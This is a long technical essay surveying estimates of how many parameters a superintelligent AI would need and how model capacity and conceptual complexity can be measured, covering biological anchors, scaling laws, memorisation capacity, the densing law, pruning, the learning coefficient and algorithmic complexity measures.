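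Ajeya Cotra used the work of her colleague Carlsmith in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She asked how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and tied her answers to several biological quantities. One anchor is a human lifetime. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ in total. Another is all of evolution since the first animals with neurons, which took about 10⁴¹ operations. For her neural-network anchors, which fall between these two, she assumed a model that does somewhat more computation than a brain and has roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. For her genome anchor, she assumed a model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, or 7.5 × 10⁸. Her anchors span 17 orders of magnitude in training computation and more than 5 in parameters.

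Cotra combined them into a single forecast, with a median date around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and many people now think even that is too late. Later reviewers have mostly defended her basic approach and trace the error mainly to one input, how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. The only study of this when she wrote found a 44-fold improvement over seven years, or about 1.7 times per year, and she rounded the rate down. Later estimates for language models are closer to 3 times per year. Over ten years, a rate of 1.7 multiplies the effect of a given amount of computation by about 200, and a rate of 3 multiplies it by about 59,000.

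Some critics suspect that Cotra's inputs were biased towards a date that sounded respectable. Her 2022 update made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, so the model had other inputs that could have been changed. But that is weak evidence of bias, and the shortage of studies is enough to explain her low estimate of that rate. Even a correct figure for the brain wouldn't have fixed the forecast. Better algorithms reduce the size a model needs for a given skill, so 10¹⁴ parameters isn't a fixed threshold.

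### An illustrative projection

It is still useful to see what simple growth would imply, as long as nobody takes it for a forecast. Suppose that the largest models today have 5 × 10¹² parameters, close to the central estimate for GPT-5.5, and that the computation developers use for training grows 5 times per year. That computation scales with parameters multiplied by training tokens, and in the Chinchilla study Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer who wants the lowest loss for a fixed amount of it should increase both at the same rate. Parameters then grow with the square root of computation:

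growth in parameters per year = √5 ≈ 2.24.

If parameter counts grow 2.24-fold a year, the number of years needed for any increase is the logarithm of that increase divided by the logarithm of 2.24. A tenfold increase would take 2.9 years. A 20-fold increase to 10¹⁴ parameters, which matches the low estimate of the number of synapses in the brain, would take 3.7 years, until about the middle of 2030. A 2,000-fold increase to 10¹⁶ would take 9.4 years, until early 2036. Because the training tokens must also increase 2,000-fold, a model with 10¹⁶ parameters would need 4 million times as much computation as today's.

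Other reasonable assumptions shift these dates by years. A model that starts at 1.5 trillion parameters, the low end of the range for GPT-5.5, reaches 10¹⁴ after 5.2 years, and one that starts at 15.1 trillion, the high end, gets there after 2.3 years. If computation grows fourfold a year instead of fivefold, reaching 10¹⁶ takes 11 years. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that developers should put more of any extra computation into parameters, which would then grow with computation to the power of 0.73. By their rule, parameter counts rise tenfold every 2 years and reach 10¹⁶ after 6.5 years.

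The rule fails for the recent past. Starting from GPT-4's reported size in March 2023, it gives about 7.4 trillion parameters for the best models of December 2024, which is 37 times Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o.

The main reason is that the rule minimises only the cost of training, and the cost of serving users pushed developers towards smaller models.

Training text is another constraint. The Chinchilla results imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, less than a hundredth of that.

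Mixture-of-experts models also weaken the rule, because Hoffmann and colleagues studied dense models. A developer can add experts without activating more of them for each token, which increases the total parameter count with little extra computation. The projection could therefore underestimate growth in total parameters and greatly overestimate growth in active ones.

### Does a superintelligence need a larger network?

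The projection also assumes that a more capable system has more parameters. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence, two of which don't need a larger network. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation or individual. The third form, quality superintelligence, is a mind vastly smarter than a human one, but even that might come from a better design rather than a larger network.

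Suppose a model with 5 trillion parameters could do the work of a good engineer. On chips that ran it 700 times as fast, it could do a month's work in about an hour without any added parameters. A million copies could divide the work of designing an aircraft. They would need a great deal of hardware, but they would all have the same weights, so the whole workforce would have the same parameter count as a single assistant. The counts would differ only if the copies kept learning and their weights diverged.

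Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, lists similar ways to exceed human level, including more neurons, higher speed, better motivation, and copies that merge what each has learned. Only the first makes the network larger. His main claim is that intelligence has a fairly simple core, a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack. As evidence, he cites the human cortex, which repeats much the same layered unit about 100 million times. The design has to fit in the genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah.

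He concludes from this that human-level AI could run at human speed on roughly one gaming graphics card, and that training it from scratch would take no more hardware than that. In his earlier post he had given a 75% chance that an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end card at the time, would be enough. He uses Carlsmith's multiplication with the lower values and gets 10¹⁴ operations per second, which he considers more than enough. He expects to need even less, because software can use the brain's methods without imitating its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. If such a system had 100 billion bits of memory, it could store about 6 billion 16-bit parameters, one twenty-eighth as many as GPT-3 has.

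Some estimates are lower. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, as saying that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level thought onto a 286, a computer chip from 1982. A 286 can address 16 megabytes of memory, enough for 8 million 16-bit parameters. Byrnes suspects this is too little for all the knowledge a person relies on. Other estimates are much higher. On the prediction site Metaculus, 108 forecasters gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for the computing power human-level AI would need five years after its first demonstration. A model using that much computing power to process ten tokens per second would have 1.5 × 10¹⁶ parameters. Byrnes considers the median at least 3,000 times too high and suggests that the forecasters had a scaled-up language model in mind.

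A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected to comparing the brain with a graphics card. The card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large tables of mostly nonzero numbers, and it would be much slower at the brain's sparse operations, in which most synapses are silent at any moment. The objection affects the hardware estimate more than the parameter count, which depends on how much a system must remember.

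The cortex is good evidence that a short set of instructions can produce a powerful learner, but weaker evidence that the learner can be small, because every brain that grows from those instructions ends up with 10¹⁴ synapses. Byrnes's low parameter count depends on his separate claim that these synapses store only 100 billion bits of learned information. He also has to assume that somebody will find the algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and none has led to a simulation with practical uses. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says he believes language models will never reach superintelligence, but he doesn't argue for it.

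He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and see today's language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. On their view the network may well keep growing, but we can't infer from this how large it would get. Gwern, who thinks scaling explains most of the progress in AI so far, writes that when people extend the scaling laws to human or superhuman performance, they generally don't get an answer in the quadrillions (10¹⁵) of parameters. He also has a proposal that would favour larger networks, though he rates it "unlikely". He suggests that brains generalise well because they have far more synapses than they need and learn in large steps from little data, and that developers should try training models of many trillions of parameters in the same way.

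No source establishes a parameter count for a superintelligence. The projected figures of 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ come from counting synapses or extending a growth rate, and neither measures what a superintelligence would need. If Byrnes is right about memory, a human-level system might have about 6 billion parameters, and a faster copy would have the same number. If models grow as in the projection, they could have 10¹⁶ parameters within a decade. The first figure is about three orders of magnitude smaller than a 5-trillion-parameter model today, and the second is about three orders larger.

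## What do the parameters store, and how many of them matter?

The figure of 6 billion parameters for a human-level system comes from the 100 billion bits that Byrnes allows for a person's learning. It assumes that the system could use all 16 bits of every parameter to store what it has learned, but trained networks store much less. Two groups of researchers trained networks on data whose information content they knew exactly, and one found that the networks stored about 2 bits per parameter and the other about 3.6. At those rates, 100 billion bits would take up 28 to 50 billion parameters.

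### How many bits fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They drew everything at random from fixed lists, except the place of work, which followed from the employer. The random draws make the information easy to count. Specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. A choice among 200 cities takes 7.6 bits, 300 universities 8.2, 100 majors 6.6 and 263 employers 8.0. With one more bit for the pronoun, the total is about 48 bits per person, not counting the name, or roughly a billion bits for 20 million people.

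The researchers turned each set of facts into a short biography, with 50 possible templates for each sentence and the sentences in random order, and trained transformers on these biographies. The wording almost never repeated, so the models had to learn the facts rather than the text. The researchers then used how well a trained model predicted the facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. The models stored 2 bits per parameter, whatever their width or depth, when each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit per parameter when each fact had appeared only 100 times. Models without feed-forward networks also came close to 2 bits per parameter, although other research has traced stored facts mainly to those networks.

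In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on strings of random tokens. These strings contain no facts or grammar to learn, so a model can predict one only by memorising it. They measured how much a model had memorised by how many fewer bits it took to write out the strings with the model's help than without it. As they added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

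The two rates can differ because one counts facts that a model can recognise in new wording and the other counts exact strings. Neither rate depends much on the number of bits used to store each parameter. When Morris and colleagues used 32 bits instead of 16, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

A model with a trillion parameters would therefore hold 2 × 10¹² bits, or 250 gigabytes, at the lower rate and 450 gigabytes at the higher one. Its file would take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The lower rate is enough to store the details of about 40 billion invented people, roughly five times the world's population. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If so, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all of it at the lower rate, and one with a trillion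 could hold more than 140 times as much.

These totals extrapolate a long way, because the largest network in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities has 6.9 million parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than a trillion. They are also closer to an upper limit than to what a real model holds. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts per layer stored 1.3 times less per parameter, which would bring the lower figure down to about 190 gigabytes. Junk text in the training data can reduce capacity much more. When it made up seven eighths of the training tokens, the capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold if each fact appeared 100 times, and 1.3-fold if each appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text cut the 20-fold loss to twofold, because the models learned which text to store.

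A real model can't memorise much of what it reads. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 can store about 29 billion bits, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one bit for every 500 tokens. Most of what it learned must be facts that many texts repeat or patterns that many texts share. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full, then memorised less as they began to learn general patterns.

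### Facts and skills

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models recite more of their training text verbatim when the model is larger, when a passage appears more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. Morris and colleagues object that recitation doesn't prove memorisation, because a model that can do arithmetic will give the right answer to a sum whether or not the sum was in its training data.

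A skill such as arithmetic can replace a great deal of storage. A table with the product of every pair of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, but anyone who knows long multiplication can do without it. There is no such method for the founding years of 810,000 towns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026), the paper behind the obscure-facts test, estimates that each founding year takes about 9 bits, since it could plausibly be any of some 500 years. Better training can't reduce those 9 bits, though it may find a shorter way to multiply.

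Li therefore divides a model's parameters into a share for facts, a share for procedures such as reasoning, and a share for language. He doesn't locate these shares in any real model, and they may well overlap. But an experiment with pruning, which sets some of a network's parameters to zero, suggests that a model can lose facts while keeping some skills. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) reports that models became much worse at recalling facts once researchers had removed more than 30% of the parameters, but could still use information given in the prompt after losing 60% to 70%.

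Size also predicts knowledge better than reasoning. Across 30 open-weight models, Li found that parameter count explained 90% of the variation in scores on his test of obscure facts and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted factual scores better than the active count did, partly because the active counts of those models fall in a narrow range, which makes them poor predictors of any score.

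### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, set out to measure how much ability developers get out of each parameter. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size ÷ actual size,

where the effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model would need to get the same scores. If a model with 2 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3. Across 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM matched or beat Mistral 7B four months after its release, with about 35% as many parameters.

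*Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, Tsinghua University's announcement of the journal version, reports that the number of parameters needed for a given score halved every 3.5 months across 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. At that rate, the number falls almost elevenfold in a year, so a score that took 70 billion parameters would take 6.5 billion a year later.

The exact rate is uncertain, partly because the reference models that Xiao and colleagues trained have between 5 million and 828 million parameters, so the effective size of any larger model is an extrapolation. They also say that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. For example, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates that the best recent models with 13 billion parameters can reach about 94% on the hardest problems in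 MATH, a collection of competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many subjects, they can reach only about 52%, and larger models keep their lead.

It is also unclear whether parameters have become more useful or developers have trained small models for longer. *A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (2025) derives a densing effect from theory. If two models get the same amount of computation, the smaller one gets more per parameter and learns more of the patterns in the data, as long as neither has reached its capacity. Density therefore rises with computing power. On this account, part of the trend comes from comparing well-trained small models with large ones whose training stopped early. Given enough computation, the larger model would learn more, because it has the capacity for more patterns.

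Other estimates put the rate lower. Xiao and colleagues note that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 266-fold in under two years, but prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept smaller margins. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that tries to remove both effects. In that estimate, efficiency improves about threefold a year, so the halving time is 7.5 months instead of 3.5. The post accepts the estimate but attributes most of the gain to distillation from larger models. That is hard to reconcile with Xiao and colleagues' finding that pruned and distilled models usually have a lower density than the models they came from. Both could be right if distillation has improved since 2024, or if the gain comes from distilling ever better models.

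### Facts don't follow the trend

If the densing law applied to facts, a new model should know more than an old one of the same size. Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. In these models, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 0.149 in the score, which runs from 0 to 1. A doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If each parameter became worth twice as much every 3.5 months, the score at a fixed size should rise by

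0.149 × 0.301 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.013 per month.

Li gives the predicted rise as +0.0129, but he found a rise of +0.0013 (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to +0.0033). This means models of a given size gained perhaps 1.6 percentage points a year, when the law predicted more than 15.

The two researchers who found errors in the first version of his test also reran this part. They compared models within the same company and the same family, left out the models used to sort the questions, and tried both scoring methods. They never found the predicted rise. This result is therefore much better supported than the size estimates for closed models.

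Published scores on other benchmarks fit the same division. At a fixed size, models gained 1.99 points a month on GPQA Diamond, 0.82 on MMLU-Pro and 0.58 on the older MMLU. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, they gained 0.03 points a month, though only ten models had published scores.

Li overstates his result when he calls it a falsification of the densing law. Xiao and colleagues measured the best models of each date on benchmarks that mostly reward skill, while Li measured typical models on rare facts. The law could fail on his test and still hold on theirs. It must eventually fail for facts, because a 16-bit parameter can't store more than 16 bits. If storage doubled every 3.5 months from 2 bits per parameter, it would reach that limit after three doublings, in less than a year.

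### A small core of skills

If skills take up less and less space and facts don't, most of a very large model may be a store of facts. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that developers should look for ways to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core. This core would be "stripped from knowledge", as quoted in Global Advisors' *Quote*, but would keep the algorithms and strategies for solving problems. Karpathy thought a billion parameters might be enough for a good core, which could look up facts when it needed them. He also thought so much memorised knowledge holds models back because they rely on it when a task is unlike anything on the internet.

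In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger thezvi accepts that carrying unneeded knowledge wastes computation but doubts that it gets in the way. He also doubts that anyone can separate knowledge cleanly from intelligence. He thinks a version of himself that was equally clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb".

This seems right for knowledge that tells you what to look up. A doctor who has never heard of a disease won't think to search for its symptoms, however good her search engine is. It seems much less right for facts such as the founding years of small towns. The pruning experiment partly supports Karpathy, since the models could still use information in the prompt after losing many of their facts. But using a prompt is an easier test than solving a new problem, and nobody has yet built the kind of core he describes and shown that it can do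 a large model's work.

A network can gain parameters without becoming harder to understand if the growth only stores more facts. Suppose a network stores the founding years of a million towns and its developer wants it to store those of ten million. It would need about ten times the storage for them and, if it stored nothing else, about ten times the parameters. But the larger network would contain no new concepts, so a person who could explain how the smaller one recognises a town's name and retrieves the year could already explain how the larger one does so for the other nine million.

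Real models don't grow only by storing more facts. GPQA scores still rise with size, and the next tenfold increase may bring new skills as well as facts. Learning some facts also teaches a model concepts, as when it learns enough chemistry to tell an acid from a base. The earlier example shows only that we can't tell from the parameter count whether a larger model has gained new skills and concepts or just more facts.

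### Removing and rounding parameters

Researchers have also tested how many parameters a network can do without. In 2019 Frankle and Carbin trained small image classifiers, removed the weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values and trained the remaining network again. Some subnetworks with less than a fifth of the original weights learned the task as well as the whole network. Frankle and Carbin called these winning tickets because they hypothesized that a large network, with its many possible subnetworks, is likely to contain a lucky one. *When Bigger is Worse* (2026), a guide to choosing models when data are scarce, takes the result as a sign of substantial redundancy.

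Language models can also do without many of their parameters, and larger models can do without a larger share. *SparseGPT* (2023) removed 60% of the weights, more than 100 billion, from each of two open models of about GPT-3's size. Their average loss on text hardly rose, even without retraining. Removing the same percentage did more harm to smaller models.

Those 100 billion parameters may still have been useful. Average loss depends mostly on common words and patterns, so a model can lose many rare facts before its average loss rises noticeably. Xiao and colleagues' finding that pruning usually lowers a model's density fits this. If the removed parameters had been useless, density would have gone up, because the model's effective size would have stayed the same while its actual size shrank.

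Quantization keeps every parameter but rounds it to fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained models from 16 bits per parameter to 8 and lost no facts. The models still stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so knowledge made up a quarter of the 8-bit file. At 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter, a loss of about two thirds. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded only after training, so a model trained to work at 4 bits may lose less.

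### Intrinsic dimension

Pruning treats parameters one at a time, but training usually changes all of them together. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) asks how many independent ways of changing them a task requires. Its method replaces the training of *D* parameters with the training of a much shorter list of numbers, *z*:

θ = θ₀ + *Pz*.

Here θ is the full list of *D* parameters, θ₀ is their random starting values, and *P* is a fixed random table that converts the *d* numbers in *z* into a change to every parameter. The researchers raise *d* from a small value until the network reaches 90% of the performance it gets from ordinary training, and they call that value of *d* the intrinsic dimension.

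The intrinsic dimension of a network with 199,210 parameters that recognises handwritten digits was about 750. Among networks of other widths and depths trained on the same digits, the largest had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only about 1.3. It depended far more on the task than on the network's size.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the method to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They took models already trained on large amounts of text and taught them a new task, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million parameters, needed about 200 numbers to reach 90% of full performance on that task. The base version, with about a third as many parameters, needed around 900. Larger models tended to have lower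 intrinsic dimensions across the tasks in the paper.

The result shows that a larger model can need a shorter description of what changes when it learns something new. It doesn't show that only 200 of RoBERTa-Large's parameters matter, because each of the 200 numbers changes all 355 million parameters a little, and the measure leaves out everything the model learned beforehand.

### The local learning coefficient

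Some researchers use singular learning theory to measure the whole trained network, including what it had already learned. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. It corrects an older formula for penalizing a model's parameters.

Suppose someone wants to send a dataset in as short a message as possible and uses a model to compress it. According to classical statistics, the length of the message is roughly

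*F* ≈ *nL* + (*d*/2) log *n*,

where *n* is the number of data points, *L* is the average loss on them at the best parameter setting, *d* is now the number of parameters in the model, and log is the natural logarithm. *F* comes out in nats, which are units of about 1.44 bits. The first term is the cost of the data points once the receiver has the model, and the second is the cost of the model. With more data, the sender can determine each parameter more precisely, to within about 1/√*n*, and it takes ½ log *n* nats to write down a number to that precision.

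For a trillion data points, ½ log *n* is about 20 bits. That is ten times what Allen-Zhu and Li found in a parameter and more than the 16 bits it takes up on disk. The formula goes wrong because it assumes that every parameter makes its own difference to the predictions. Watanabe showed that for models where this is false, a different number takes the place of *d*/2:

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*.

This number, λ, is called the learning coefficient, or the local learning coefficient when researchers measure it around one trained network. It is at most *d*/2.

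The simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. It has two parameters, so *d*/2 is 1. But only the product *ab* affects the output, so doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves the predictions unchanged. λ is ½, the same as for a model with one parameter.

More generally, λ describes how quickly the share of acceptable parameter settings shrinks as the standard gets stricter. If we accept any setting whose loss is within ε of the minimum, the share of nearby settings that qualify shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Making ε 100 times smaller cuts that share 100-fold if λ is 1, but only about tenfold if λ is ½. When λ is low, a sender can describe the network imprecisely and still get its predictions almost exactly right.

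λ can stay the same while a network grows. Consider one that turns 10 inputs into 10 outputs through a middle layer of 30 units and does nothing but weighted sums. It has 10 × 30 + 30 × 10 = 600 parameters, so *d*/2 is 300. However, its two tables multiply together into a single 10 × 10 table, and those 100 numbers determine everything it does. Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out λ for networks of this kind, and here it is 50. With 300 units in the middle layer, the network has 6,000 parameters and *d*/2 rises to 3,000, but λ is still 50.

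Language models apply a simple rule between their weighted sums, so their tables don't collapse like this and nobody can calculate λ exactly. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes a way to estimate it. Researchers run a noisy version of the training procedure that keeps the parameters near their trained values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. If the loss rises only slightly, many directions of change make little difference and λ is low.

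*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects this estimate with the methods of the previous sections. The study compressed models from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text, by quantization, by replacing large tables with products of smaller ones, and in other ways. The higher a model's estimated λ, the less it could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. The relation was close, and for some methods it was nearly linear. This is good evidence that λ measures something real about a trained network, though the models were far smaller than today's best. How λ changes between a billion parameters and a trillion is still an open question.

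Even a precise answer would measure information, not how hard the network is to understand. Each random birthday that a network memorises makes it harder to compress and should raise λ, but a person who knows how the network looks up one birthday needs no new idea to understand how it looks up the next.

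## If not by parameters, how can conceptual complexity be measured?

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112. You add two numbers as usual and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 = 37. Representing this operation can take very different amounts of space.

As a table, it has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. But one line of the programming language Python prints the whole table:

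`print([(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)])`

This line has 58 characters. At 8 bits each, that is 464 bits, or about half a percent of the table.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute the same sum almost perfectly. The dimensions they list add up to about 227,000 parameters. At 16 bits each, these would take up 3.6 million bits, about 42 times as much as the table and nearly 8,000 times as much as the program, even though the program does everything the network does.

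### What the network learned

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds. It turns each number into an angle, as if moving a hand around a dial. For a whole number *k*, which they call a frequency, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle and combines those of *a* and *b* with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

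It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

One frequency isn't enough to clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1, because eight steps take the hand nearly all the way round. With *k* = 35, the same answer scores −0.990. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

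When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, it did worse than chance. When they removed everything else, its loss fell by 70%. Four other training runs produced the same algorithm with different frequencies. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites work by Zhong and colleagues, who named this algorithm the "clock", found that networks can also do the sum with another, the "pizza", and showed that a network can run several algorithms in parallel.

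The shortest explanation therefore depends on what we want to explain. Knowing that the network adds modulo 113 is enough to predict its output, but explaining how it computes the sum takes half a page of trigonometry.

The explanation also changed during training, although the network had 227,000 parameters throughout. Training used only 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and for the first 1,400 passes through this data the network memorised the answers. A table of those answers would take about 26,000 bits. The trigonometric algorithm then formed gradually, and by 14,000 passes the network had discarded the memorised answers.

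### The shortest program

The one-line program suggests a measure that doesn't depend on how something happens to be stored. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops:

*K*(*x*) = min { length of *p* : program *p* outputs *x* }.

Changing the programming language changes the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* by at most a fixed number of bits, however long *x* is. In Python, the complexity of the addition table is at most 464 bits, and finding a shorter program would lower that bound.

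No general method can find the shortest program. You would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those run for so long that you can't tell whether they will ever stop. It's also nearly impossible to prove that an object is complex. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Every formal system of mathematics has a limit *L*, and the system can't prove that any particular object has a Kolmogorov complexity greater than *L*. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. A large language model probably has no description anywhere near that short, but nobody can prove it.

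Kolmogorov complexity also rates random noise as most complex. Suppose we fill the table's 12,769 entries with random numbers from 0 to 112. Fewer than one random string in a thousand has a program even 10 bits shorter than itself, so the random table almost certainly has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 87,000 bits. That is nearly 190 times the addition table's complexity, although there is nothing to understand about the random table except that its numbers were drawn at random. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* says Kolmogorov complexity is really a measure of randomness.

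### Separating structure from noise

Several later measures divide a description into a part for structure and a part for noise. Suppose a clerk copies out the addition table and gets 1% of the entries wrong at random. The shortest description of his copy gives the rule for addition and then lists the mistakes. The rule takes 464 bits, and the positions and wrong values of about 128 mistakes take about 1,900 more. This is a **two-part code**, like the compressed message behind the local learning coefficient, and its length is

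description length = *L*(*H*) − log₂ *P*(*x* | *H*).

Here *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to write down a model *H* of the data, and *P*(*x* | *H*) is the probability that *H* gives the data *x*. The best model has the shortest total.

**Sophistication**, which Moshe Koppel proposed in 1988, measures only the model's share. Its simplest version is the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest set in which *x* is a typical member. The clerk's copy is a typical member of the set of addition tables with 1% of the entries wrong, so its sophistication is little more than 464 bits. The random table is a typical member of the set of all tables of its size, which takes even fewer bits to describe.

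The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd had a similar idea, **effective complexity**, which is the Kolmogorov complexity of an object's regularities alone. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) later made it precise. But someone must decide what counts as a regularity. A mathematician would treat the clerk's mistakes as noise, while his employer might notice that they were all made late on Friday afternoons. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) lists this boundary between structure and noise as the measure's main weakness.

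Neither measure accounts for how long a program runs. A short program could find the best move in every chess position by trying every possible continuation, but it would need far longer than the age of the universe. Perfect chess play is therefore hardly more complex than the rules of chess when measured by Kolmogorov complexity, sophistication or effective complexity.

Charles Bennett's **logical depth** (1988) instead measures running time, the number of steps the shortest program for an object takes to produce it. Perfect chess is therefore very deep, while the random table is shallow because its shortest program only prints a stored copy. A program a few bits longer than the shortest might finish much sooner, so Bennett's full definition also considers near-shortest programs, as *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*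 (2015) explains.

Sophistication and depth are related. Finzi and colleagues cite a result that as sophistication rises, the running time of the best program grows faster than any computable function. Anything a real process can make in a reasonable time, including a trained network, therefore tends to have low sophistication, which makes the measure much less useful for comparing networks than it first appears. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves a similar relation between sophistication and depth.

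### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers who can't run a program forever. They consider only programs that finish within a time limit *T* and pick the program *P* that gives the shortest two-part code for the data *X*:

minimise |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

|*P*| is the length of the program, and the other term is the average number of bits needed for the data once you have the program. They call the length of the best program the **epiplexity** of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", and the remaining bits its time-bounded entropy.

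The time limit matters for pseudorandom numbers. Their Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program can generate them from a short secret key. But an observer without the key can't tell them from noise in any reasonable time, and finds nothing to learn from them. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, the numbers have near-maximum entropy and near-zero epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, as does most of cryptography.

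An observer with limited time may also need a longer description than the program that produced the data. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die by a simple rule that depends on their neighbours. Given unlimited time, you could simulate the grid from the rule alone, but with less time you would do better to learn the kinds of object that appear and how each one moves. Similarly, you can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but good players spend years learning openings and endgames because they can't calculate everything from the rules. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, also ended up as a large network.

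To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network on the data and add up how far its loss at each step is above its final loss. If the loss over a billion training tokens averages 0.2 bits per token above its final value, the estimate is 200 million bits. They also use a more rigorous method, in which one network learns from text that another generates. This method usually gives lower values but ranks datasets in much the same order.

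The proof, though, shows only that data with high epiplexity exist, without giving an example, and the amount it guarantees grows only with the logarithm of the data's length. The larger values come from experiments with networks, so they may partly reflect how those networks learn.

The table compares the measures on random noise, on a list of unrelated facts such as the founding years of a million towns, and on the output of a short program that runs for a long time.

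| Measure | Random noise | List of unrelated facts | Output of a short, slow program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Highest possible | High | Low |
| Sophistication | Low | Low | Low |
| Effective complexity | Low | Depends on what counts as a regularity | Low |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | High |
| Epiplexity, as estimated with networks | Low | High if the facts recur in the data | Low for pseudorandom numbers, higher for the Game of Life |

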